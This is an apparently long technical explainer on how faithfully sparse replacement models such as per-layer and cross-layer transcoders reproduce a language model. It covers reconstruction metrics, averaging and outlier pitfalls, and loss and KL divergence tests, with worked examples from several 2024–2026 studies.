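# Measuring how faithfully sparse replacement models reproduce the original network

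## Sparse replacement models and what it means to match the original

A sparse replacement model is a version of a neural network in which researchers have swapped some of the original parts for ones that are easier to interpret. They use it to trace how the network arrives at a particular output. This is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks compute internally. Most replacement models imitate language models and replace their multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which do much of the processing. The imitation is rarely perfect, so any finding about the replacement raises the question of how closely it matches the original, and "matching" can mean several things.

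### How a transformer computes its output

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every possible next token. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin".

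For each token the model keeps a vector, often thousands of numbers long, that it updates layer by layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice, once through attention and once through the MLP:

$$x' = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x' + \text{MLP}(x')$$

Attention moves information between token positions, so the position of "is" can use what the model has computed about "Dallas". The MLP then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into next-token probabilities.

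Inside the MLP, one matrix maps the input to a wider vector, a nonlinear function acts on each entry, and a second matrix maps the result back to the residual stream. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons. A typical neuron is hard to use as a unit for tracing a computation because it responds strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that this is still a hypothesis for large language models and that polysemanticity can also arise in other ways.

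*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a second obstacle. An interpretable direction in the network's activations typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. How strongly one such direction before an MLP affects another after it varies with the input, so a connection measured on one prompt may not hold on the next.

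The case against neurons has since weakened somewhat. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, tested Google's open model Gemma 3 4B and found a neuron's strongest activations about as easy to interpret as those of the learned units that usually replace neurons. When they included weaker activations too, the neurons were harder to interpret than the learned units.

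### Transcoders

A transcoder is the usual substitute for an MLP layer. It is a much wider MLP with one hidden layer, and nearly all of its hidden units are zero on any given token. Each hidden unit is a feature that reads a direction from the original MLP's input and writes one or more directions to the output.

In the simplest design each layer of the network has a transcoder of its own, whose features write only to that layer's output. This is a per-layer transcoder (PLT). For an MLP input $x$, Dunefsky and colleagues define it as

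$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each feature's reading direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and adds an offset. ReLU sets negative results to zero, and the numbers left in $z$ are the features' activations. The decoder multiplies each activation by that feature's writing direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and sums the results into $\hat{y}$, the reconstruction of the MLP's output. Training minimises

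$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error and the second pushes activations towards zero. A larger $\lambda$ buys sparsity at the price of accuracy. Many later transcoders use other activation functions: TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values, and JumpReLU zeroes any value below a learned threshold. Some also have a skip connection, a linear term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ in the output, which according to *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) improves the fit at no cost to interpretability scores.

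This gives a simple rule for tracing how one feature directly affects a later one at the same token. The effect is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its writing direction with the later feature's reading direction. Only the activation depends on the prompt.

PLTs have an awkward habit of producing long chains, in which near-identical features at successive layers each activate the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) instead, whose features read at one layer and write to that layer and all later ones. For layer $\ell$, with $x^\ell$ the residual stream that the features read,

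$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ is the decoder from features at layer $\ell'$ to the output of layer $\ell$. For example, the reconstruction of layer 10's output sums contributions from features at layers 1 to 10. All the encoders and decoders are trained together to minimize the squared error summed over layers plus a sparsity penalty. This design is larger than a set of PLTs because a network of $L$ layers needs $L(L+1)/2$ decoder matrices instead of $L$. For 36 layers, that is 666 matrices instead of 36.

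A transcoder's size is given by its dictionary size, the number of features available, and its sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on a token. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base with a dictionary size of 32,768 features per layer, or about 1.18 million in total. The main version had a total L0 of 360, an average of 10 per layer, so roughly 3 in every 10,000 features were active at once. Per-layer and total figures differ here by a factor of 36, so comparisons between papers can easily go wrong when one reports per-layer figures and another reports totals.

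### The replacement model and the local replacement model

With a transcoder trained for every MLP layer, researchers can replace all the MLPs at once. In the resulting replacement model, attention works as before, but each layer adds the reconstruction $\hat{y}$ to the residual stream instead of the true MLP output $y$, with no correction for the difference. The transcoders were trained on the original network's activations, but all except the first now read a residual stream altered by earlier errors, so errors can compound. Ameisen and colleagues built a replacement model from the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) they trained for an 18-layer model, and its top next-token prediction matched the original's on only about half of their test prompts.

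The replacement model alone is an unreliable basis for explaining what the original did on a particular prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt and record the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position), the normalisation denominators (the factors by which the network rescales the residual stream before each step), and the transcoder's error $e = y - \hat{y}$ at every layer and token. The local replacement model holds the recorded patterns and denominators constant and adds the errors back in. Holding the patterns and denominators constant makes the direct effects of features on one another linear, so researchers can split each feature's input into exact contributions.

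The correction at each layer is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} + e^{\ell} = \hat{y}^{\ell} + (y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}) = y^{\ell}$$

Both models start from the same token vectors. With attention frozen, the first transcoder receives the same input as the first MLP, and its corrected output equals the MLP's. The second layer therefore starts from an identical residual stream. The same argument applies to each later layer, so both models produce the same next-token probabilities.

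So the match follows from algebra and holds for any transcoder, however bad. If every CLT feature stayed at zero, the error terms would equal each MLP's full output, and the two models would still agree exactly. Agreement on the studied prompt is therefore no evidence of fidelity. With a better transcoder, more of the computation runs through features and less through error terms, which nobody can interpret. Researchers score that split on attribution graphs, which map the linear effects of tokens, features and errors for one prompt.

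The recorded errors and attention patterns are also specific to that one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. If a researcher suppresses a feature, the stored errors stay the same, even though the original network might have responded differently.

### Three questions about fidelity

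The literature uses "fidelity" and "faithfulness" loosely. Dunefsky and colleagues label the squared error in their training objective "faithfulness loss", and then measure a transcoder's faithfulness by how much the language model's prediction loss rises with the transcoder in place. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" for something else again, the extent to which the original really uses the mechanisms found in the replacement. Behind these usages are three separate questions:

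- Does each layer's output match? Researchers feed the original MLP's inputs to the transcoder and compare the two outputs, commonly by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), the squared error relative to the variance of the true output.
- Does the whole model's output match? Here they run the network with one or more transcoders in place and compare next-token predictions, for instance by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
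- Does the replacement compute the output in the same way? To find out, they perturb both models internally and check whether the effects agree.

On the Dallas prompt, a replacement model can match the original in some ways but not others. Suppose the original works in two steps, with a middle layer that derives "Texas" from "Dallas" and a late layer that derives "Austin" from "Texas" and "capital". A CLT could imitate this with one early feature that responds to "Dallas" and "capital" together and writes the Texas direction to the middle layer's output and the Austin direction to the late layer's output. Every layer's output and the final answer would match the original, but "Texas" would play no part in producing "Austin". Another set of transcoders might get both steps right but make a small error at every layer, and these errors could add up until the model ranks "Houston" above "Austin".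 A transcoder might also miss a large part of some layer's output that has no bearing on this answer, in which case the model would still answer "Austin" despite the poor reconstruction.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku itself uses a two-step route alongside a more direct shortcut. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features identified from a parallel prompt about Oakland, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". The same swap would have changed nothing in the one-feature imitation above.

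*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) gives an example of such an imitation, using a tiny two-layer network with hand-set weights, so its true computation is known. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second computes their AND. A CLT trained on all sixteen possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Instead, eight first-layer features formed a lookup table, and their extra decoders wrote the final result directly to the second layer's output. The training objective favours this shortcut because giving an active feature more decoders adds little to the sparsity penalty, while activating another feature at a later layer adds much more.

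A reader of the study's online version objected that such a mismatch matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. The reader's standard is enough for forecasting behaviour, but not for determining whether a model reasoned its way to "Austin" or looked it up.

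PLTs are less prone to this kind of divergence because each feature can write only to the layer at which it reads. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this constraint to requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. Good layer-by-layer reconstruction is therefore some evidence of a shared mechanism, but the mechanisms can still differ within a single layer. Olah trained a transcoder to reproduce a layer that computes absolute values, using training data in which one repeated point made up 5% of the examples. The transcoder learned a feature specific to that point, although the original layer processes it in the same way as any other.

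Researchers don't know the true circuit in a full-sized language model, so they can't compare a replacement against it, but they can check whether different replacements contradict each other. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that PLTs gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen features, which their CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The PLT version also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another, while the CLT version did not show this. They accept that if the original model does work that way, their CLT is mechanistically unfaithful on this prompt.

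A circuit traced in a replacement model describes that model, and it supports claims about the original only as far as the two agree. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that matching outputs is a purely behavioural test, so it cannot distinguish two mechanisms that always give the same result. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by intervening in the original model, as they did with Texas and California. This works for mechanisms that appear in the graph, but Barez and colleagues raise the harder case of researchers who look for a "deception circuit" in the replacement and find none. The original may still have one, and the replacement would then have no feature they could use to test for it.

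## Reconstruction error at each layer

The most direct test of a transcoder compares its output with the original MLP's, one layer at a time. Every transcoder receives the original network's activations, so an error at one layer cannot affect the input to the next. Researchers report the result in several ways, and the same reconstructions can score anywhere from 0.05% to 50% depending on how they average the errors.

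### Measures of error

Write $y$ for the true MLP output at a token, $\hat{y}$ for the reconstruction, $\bar{y}$ for the mean of $y$ over all tokens and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over tokens. The fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert_2^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

The denominator of the FVU is the error of a trivial substitute that outputs the same average vector for every token. An FVU of 0 therefore means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than this substitute. The FVU can also exceed 1, as it did when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Gemma 3 4B and set the rest to zero.

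"Normalised mean squared error" is a looser term. Some authors use it for FVU, while others divide by the average squared norm $\mathbb{E}\lVert y \rVert_2^2$, without subtracting the mean first. The two denominators are related by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y \rVert_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert_2^2 + \lVert \bar{y} \rVert_2^2$$

so the uncentred version can never be higher than FVU. If the mean vector makes up half of the average squared norm, an uncentred error of 10% is an FVU of 20%. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model (10 million features in total, total L0 of 88) and 21.7% for the largest on Claude 3.5 Haiku (30 million features in total, total L0 of 235). Those numbers are comparable with another paper's FVU only if the denominators are the same.

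The L2 error ratio uses lengths instead of squared lengths:

$$\text{L2 error ratio} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y \rVert_2}$$

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports an L2 error ratio below 0.3 for every MLP and attention layer it replaces with a sparse model. Variance explained is above 0.6, so the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is below 0.4. If all tokens had equal norms and equal errors, an error ratio of 0.3 would correspond to a squared error of 9%. The FVU can be much higher than 9% because the two limits need not come from the same layer, centring shrinks the denominator of the FVU, and squaring gives extra weight to the tokens with the largest errors.

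Cosine similarity compares directions only:

$$\cos(y, \hat{y}) = \frac{y \cdot \hat{y}}{\lVert y \rVert_2\,\lVert \hat{y} \rVert_2}$$

A reconstruction that is exactly twice too long has a perfect cosine similarity of 1, although its squared error is as large as the squared norm of the output itself. For a single token, with $r = \lVert \hat{y} \rVert_2 / \lVert y \rVert_2$, the two measures are linked by

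$$\frac{\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert y \rVert_2^2} = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cos(y, \hat{y})$$

When two vectors have equal lengths, a cosine similarity of 0.8 is equivalent to a squared error of 40%, though it sounds much better. Even the best choice of length only reduces the error to 36%. Ameisen and colleagues report roughly these values (0.8 and 0.4) in one of their perturbation tests.

### Averaging and outlier tokens

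FVU as defined above divides the total error over all tokens by the total variance. Another definition computes a ratio for each token and averages the ratios, which gives more weight to tokens whose outputs lie close to the mean. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, noticed that two widely used software packages, SAELens and SAEBench, used this per-token average under the same name. He found the problem while using a deliberately crude method that sorted the activations at one layer of the small model Pythia-70M into 4,096 clusters and replaced each activation with the centre of its cluster. When he corrected his computation, the variance explained fell from 80.4% to 72.0%. He attributed most of the drop to the definition, since a missing mean subtraction had made hardly any difference. The two definitions gave roughly proportional results across the dictionaries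 he compared, so either can rank methods, but the proportion differed between layers.

The choice matters most when a few tokens have very large activations. Suppose a test set has ten tokens. One has an output with a squared norm of 10,000, and the transcoder reconstructs it perfectly. The other nine each have an output with a squared norm of 1 and a squared error of 0.5. The total error is 4.5 and the total squared norm is 10,009.

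| Measure | All ten tokens | Outlier dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, pooled and uncentred | 0.045% | 50% |
| Squared error, averaged per token | 45% | 50% |
| L2 error ratio | 5.8% | 71% |

Centring doesn't fix this. If the nine small outputs average to zero, it only moves the pooled error from 0.045% to 0.050%. An outlier can also inflate the pooled error. If the transcoder reconstructed the nine ordinary tokens exactly but made a squared error of 1,000 on the outlier, the pooled error would be about 10%, and dropping the outlier would bring it to zero.

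Real language models have such tokens. Researchers call their extreme values massive activations, and they often fall on the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured what they do to reported scores. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) resembles a transcoder, but it reconstructs a set of activations from those same activations instead of predicting an MLP's output from its input. In the middle layers of the models they studied, 70–99.9% of the variance in the residual stream lay along a single direction, which the SAEs reconstructed almost perfectly. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

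$$\text{FVU} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1 - w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

and with the first term close to zero, the error on everything else is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported FVU. This approximation was accurate to within 0.2%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance overall and left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, so the reported figure understated the remaining error by a factor of about 890.

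These results are for the residual stream. For transcoders, which reconstruct MLP outputs, the problem should be worst at the early layers that write the massive values.

Excluding tokens with extreme activation norms usually corrects the score. On Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs, the error outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the reported error. Delisle and Tan then removed the roughly 0.8% of activations with the largest norms, which reduced this ratio to about 1.03. Excluding only the first position is less reliable. It cut the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

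Another remedy is to rescale every token's activation to a common size before reconstructing it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains that tokens then count equally instead of in proportion to their norm. Delisle and Tan scored one GPT-2 dictionary with and without rescaling. The error outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total in the original units and 1.03 times the total in the rescaled units.

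*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which SAEs reconstructed the massive activations badly. At layers 6–15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The study excludes tokens whose squared norm is more than 20 times the layer's median. Excluding them changed the uncentred explained variance by less than 0.03 for every model except Qwen3-8B.

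The exclusion rules are easy to confuse. Zhuo and colleagues also use a factor of 20, but they apply it to the norm, relative to the batch mean, rather than to the squared norm. A norm 20 times the average has a square 400 times the square of the average, so their rule keeps many tokens that the other would exclude.

### Four sparsity methods on Qwen3-8B-Base

In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues, mostly at ByteDance's research group Seed, compared four ways of deciding which CLT features are active on a token. They trained one CLT with each method on Qwen3-8B-Base, using 32,768 features per layer and 3.2 billion tokens of general text, written-out reasoning and instruction data. They measured FVU on held-out text from the same mixture, pooling over tokens within each layer and taking an unweighted average over the 36 layers.

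In a plain average, a layer with small outputs counts as much as one with large outputs. If one layer has a variance of 100 and an FVU of 5%, and another has a variance of 1 and an FVU of 50%, the plain average is 27.5%, but pooling the two layers gives 5.4%. Zhuo and colleagues also dropped outlier tokens in both training and evaluation, and nearly all of these were the first token of a sequence. Their scores therefore don't show how well the CLTs reconstruct first tokens, which every prompt has.

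The simplest method, Per-Layer TopK, keeps the 10 strongest features in each layer, or 360 in total. Cross-Layer TopK, the method they propose, also keeps 360, but it ranks the features of all layers together and lets the winners fall in any layer. The score of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$s_i^{\ell} = \max(z_i^{\ell}, 0)\,\bigl\lVert \bigl[\,w_i^{\ell \to \ell};\ \dots;\ w_i^{\ell \to L}\,\bigr] \bigr\rVert_2$$

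where $z_i^\ell$ is the encoder's output for that feature and the square brackets join its writing directions for all the layers it writes to into one long vector. The score is thus the overall size of what the feature would write. For the first quarter of training the budget shrinks gradually from 3,600 features to 360.

Cross-Layer BatchTopK shares the budget across layers and across all tokens in a training batch, so difficult tokens can use more than 360 features and easy ones fewer. JumpReLU has no fixed budget, but a penalty during training pushes the average number of active features towards a target, which is also 360 here.

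| Method | Total L0 | FVU | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, in training | 360 | 26.98% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, at inference | 289 | 29.04% | not given |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |

Dead features are those that did not activate once in the last 8.2 million or so training tokens.

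The gap between the two TopK methods is 0.57 points, or about 2% of the error. That alone would be weak evidence, since there is only one value per method and no range across training runs, but the differences between individual layers are larger and follow a clear pattern.

JumpReLU did worst even though it used the most features. Its penalty grows with the square of the distance from the target number of active features, so it weakened as training neared the target, and the number stalled at 452. Two fifths of its dictionary was also dead, which left roughly 19,000 usable features per layer. The training setup may partly explain the result. Zhuo and colleagues found JumpReLU sensitive to the strength of the penalty, and Ameisen and colleagues trained their JumpReLU CLTs with a different penalty.

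BatchTopK had the lowest FVU in training but lost this advantage at inference, where there is no large mixed batch across which to select activations. Each feature needs a fixed threshold instead. Zhuo and colleagues set it by averaging the feature's smallest surviving activation in each of 1,000 training batches, leaving out batches where the feature never fired. Since features tend to fire in bursts, the average comes from the batches where the feature was most active, and the threshold ends up too high, especially for rare features. As a result, only 289 features were active per token and FVU rose to 29.04%. Having fewer active features probably accounts for less than half of the rise, since by the study's scaling law a CLT trained for 289 features would have an FVU of about 28%. The training FVU also comes from training data and the inference FVU from held-out data, so the comparison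 does not completely isolate the effect of the thresholds.

An FVU of 27% is ordinary for a CLT on an open model. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70–80% of the variance, which is an FVU of 20–30%. The comparison is rough because the models and dictionary sizes differ.

### Differences between layers

Under Per-Layer TopK, FVU averaged 27% but varied widely between layers. It was about 5–12% in the first few layers and rose to over 40% in layers 15–19. It was around 25% near the end of the network, then fell below 4% in the last layer.

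Each layer in a CLT has the same budget of 10 active features, but later layers can use more because they also receive output from features in earlier layers. The first layer's reconstruction can draw on 10 active features, layer 17's on 170 and the last layer's on all 360. The middle layers are hard to reconstruct even though they have far more features available than the first layers. The last layer's low error is harder to interpret because that layer has the most features available.

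Cross-Layer TopK shifted active features towards the middle layers. Most of layers 10–22 had 12–14 active features of their own, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, while the last layer had 0.90. Across layers 5–27, the number of features a layer received correlated at 0.85 with that layer's FVU under the fixed budget. JumpReLU, which can also shift features between layers, peaked in the same layer but varied much more, from 1.35 to 28.49 features per layer.

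The moving budget improved reconstruction in the first 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine. It lowered FVU by 1.3–1.6 points in layers 15–19. The largest gain was 2.0 points, in layer 1, and the largest loss was 2.2 points, in layer 35. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much the late layers matter for the intended use, which a plain average doesn't reflect because it weights all layers equally. It seems to have been worthwhile for circuit tracing, since Cross-Layer TopK also had the best attribution-graph scores of the four methods.

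The early layers got more features than their low error seems to require. Layer 3, for example, had 13.8. This is probably because extra writing directions are penalized very little, which also produced the lookup table in the XOR network. TopK methods don't penalize them at all, because they limit only the number of active features. The ranking score also tends to be higher for early features. A feature in layer 1 has 36 writing directions, while one in layer 36 has only one. If all of these directions are equally long, the layer 1 feature scores six times as high at the same activation.

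JumpReLU training usually penalises the length of a feature's decoder vectors, but it concatenates them first, and concatenating four vectors of equal length gives a vector only twice as long as one of them.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar imbalance in GPT-2 small. In a JumpReLU CLT with about 10,000 features per layer, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. When the researchers trained PLTs on all layers jointly under otherwise matched conditions, the number of active features stayed even across layers, so the imbalance comes from the cross-layer design rather than the activations. The exact form of the penalty may matter less. One reader who trained CLTs on Qwen 3 wrote that penalising each layer's writing directions separately made little difference to how active features were distributed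 across layers.

The last layer of the Cross-Layer TopK model has less than one active feature of its own per token, so most of its reconstruction comes from features that read the residual stream earlier, before the later attention and MLP layers have acted. A low FVU in a late layer like this shows that much of the layer's output is predictable from earlier states, but it is weaker evidence that the CLT has captured what the layer itself does.

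### The size of an error and its importance

Even a fair, well-defined FVU measures only how closely the transcoder approximates each MLP, on average, when it gets the original network's activations on text like the test set. The 27% for Qwen3-8B-Base applies to that mixture of text, and the error could be much higher on an unusual prompt.

A high score also doesn't prove that the features correspond to real units of the model's computation. Heimersheim's clusters explained 72–87% of the variance in two layers of Pythia-70M after the correction, close to what basic SAEs achieve, even though each activation was represented only by the label of its nearest cluster. The SAEs in his comparison were small and probably weak, and better ones often explain more than 90% of the variance, so he did not treat the result as evidence for or against SAEs.

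A larger problem is that an error's size doesn't show how much it matters. FVU weights each part of an MLP's output by how much it varies, regardless of whether later layers use it. On the Dallas prompt, a large error can leave the answer unchanged, while missing a small component that determines whether the answer is "Austin" or "Houston" would hardly affect the FVU. Draye and colleagues describe reconstruction error as a proxy for the graph score they care about, and they train on it because optimising the score directly gave unstable results. However, improving the proxy doesn't always help. When Shabalin and Piotrowski added extra terms to their neuron-based replacement, its FVU fell but its next-token predictions came no closer to the original model's.

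## Loss and KL divergence when one layer is replaced

To measure how much a transcoder's reconstruction error affects the network's predictions, researchers replace an MLP's output with the transcoder's and compare the new predictions with the original ones. In the simplest version, they replace only one MLP. Nothing before that MLP changes, so the transcoder receives the original input, and any change in the predictions comes from its own error.

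### Procedure

1. Run the original model on held-out text and store its next-token probabilities at every position.
2. Run it again on the same text as far as the chosen MLP. Feed the MLP's input to the transcoder and add the reconstruction $\hat{y}$ to the residual stream instead of the true output $y$, at every token.
3. Let the later layers run normally. They compute new attention patterns and normalisation factors from the altered residual stream. Unlike in a local replacement model, nothing is frozen and nobody adds the error back.
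4. Compare the two sets of probabilities.

The same test applies to a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on MLP outputs. The MLP runs first, and then the SAE's reconstruction replaces the MLP's output.

Attention can carry an error from one position to later ones. On the Dallas prompt, a bad reconstruction at "Dallas" can change the prediction at "is".

### Comparing the predictions

At each position, the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Cross-entropy degradation is the average rise in this loss. With $p_t$ for the original model's probabilities at position $t$, $q_t$ for those after the replacement, and $x_t$ for the true next token,

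$$\Delta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \bigl[\ln p_t(x_t) - \ln q_t(x_t)\bigr]$$

Natural logarithms give the result in nats. A degradation of 0.1 nats means the true token typically gets about 10% less probability than before.

KL divergence compares the whole distributions and doesn't use the true token:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_{i} p(i)\,\ln\frac{p(i)}{q(i)}$$

Researchers sum the KL divergence over every token in the vocabulary and then average it over positions. Its value depends on which distribution comes first. With the original distribution first, as is usual in this work, the divergence gives most weight to tokens to which the original model assigns high probability, and it becomes very large if the replacement assigns one of them a probability near zero.

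Suppose there are only three possible tokens:

| Token | Original | After replacement | Change in loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.18 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.69 |

The KL divergence is $0.6 \times 0.182 - 0.1 \times 0.693 \approx 0.040$ nats. In the opposite direction, it is 0.047 nats. The first token is still the most likely, so this position counts as a match in top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. If the third token was the true one, the loss has fallen by 0.69 nats, so the damaged model looks better than the original by that measure.

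Rises and falls in loss like these can cancel in an average. For example, suppose 24 positions have the same probabilities, and the first token is correct at 19 of them and the third token at the other 5. The loss rises by 0.182 at each of the 19 positions and falls by 0.693 at each of the 5, so the total change is almost zero. The KL divergence can't cancel this way because it is never negative. It is 0.040 at every position, so its average is also 0.040.

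If next tokens occurred with the original model's probabilities, the expected rise in cross-entropy loss would equal the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions. Real text doesn't follow those probabilities, so the two measures differ. The rise in loss measures how much worse the altered model predicts text, while KL divergence measures how far its predictions are from the original's. KL divergence is closer to what fidelity means, although many papers report only the rise in loss.

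Top-1 agreement is easy to understand but crude. It counts a change from (0.41, 0.40, 0.19) to (0.40, 0.41, 0.19) as a disagreement, though the KL divergence is only 0.0002 nats, and a change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.51, 0.49) as agreement, though the KL divergence is 0.35 nats. Top-1 agreement also differs from top-1 accuracy, the share of positions at which a model's first choice is the true next token.

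All of these measures are averages over text. An average degradation of 0.03 nats could come from a slight degradation on every token, or from a degradation of 3 nats on one token in a hundred and none on the others. A degradation of 3 nats would cut the probability of "Austin" by a factor of 20.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

It is hard to tell whether a degradation of 0.1 nats is good or bad without knowing how much the layer contributes in the first place. Many papers therefore compare it with the damage from removing the layer's output altogether, which researchers call ablation:

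$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{replaced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one that does no better than ablation. It depends heavily on the ablated model's loss. The same transcoder, raising the loss from 3.0 to 3.1, scores 50% if ablation raises the loss to 3.2 and 98% if ablation raises it to 8.0.

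Two common ways to ablate a layer are zero ablation, which replaces its output with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation, which replaces it with the average output over a dataset. Mean ablation is the stricter baseline if later layers rely on the constant part of the output, because zero ablation removes that part too. Suppose the original loss is 3.0, mean ablation gives 3.2 and zero ablation gives 3.4. A transcoder that always produced the mean vector would recover 0% against mean ablation but 50% against zero ablation. Its FVU would be 1, so only the mean-ablation score would match the FVU in showing that it had learned nothing about individual tokens.

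The choice of baseline matters even more for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Zeroing one MLP's output removes one contribution among many, but zeroing the residual stream removes everything the network has computed up to that point. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that the loss then rises so much that even a very poor reconstruction scores well. The study's largest SAE, with 16 million features, replaced GPT-4's residual stream five sixths of the way through the network and recovered 98.2% of the loss. If zeroing the stream raised the loss by 8 nats, for example, the missing 1.8% would be an increase of 0.14 nats, which is substantial for a language model.

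Zero ablation is still common. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) and *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, both use it as the baseline for loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does too, measuring loss recovered in the residual stream on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. The choice of baseline doesn't change the ranking of dictionaries compared at the same point in the same model, because they all share that baseline. The percentages can mislead in comparisons between layers or models, where the raw losses are more useful.

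### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders in 2024

Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to run this test thoroughly on transcoders. They asked whether transcoders were less accurate than SAEs, the standard tool at the time. A transcoder has the harder task because, unlike an SAE, it isn't given the output it has to reconstruct.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, with dictionaries 32 times as wide as the residual stream (24,576 features for GPT-2 small and 65,536 for Pythia-1.4B). They trained each one on 60 million tokens of web text and varied the sparsity penalty between runs. They then measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens to get a curve of loss against L0 for each method, with the original model as the best case and mean ablation as the worst.

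On all three models the transcoders did as well as the SAEs or better at a given sparsity, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. The comparison may have favoured the transcoders, because Dunefsky and colleagues chose the learning rate by tuning transcoders and then used it for both methods. They note that a wider search might have put the SAEs ahead.

They give exact numbers for one closely matched pair at layer 15 of Pythia-410M:

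| | L0 at this layer | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 44.04 | 3.35 |
| SAE on MLP inputs | 47.85 | 3.36 |

Dunefsky and colleagues chose this transcoder and SAE to compare interpretability because the two were so similar, so the pair is not evidence that transcoders are better. The SAE also differs from those in the main comparison because it reconstructs the MLP's input. Even where the losses match, the transcoder and SAE may make different errors, a question the researchers left to later work.

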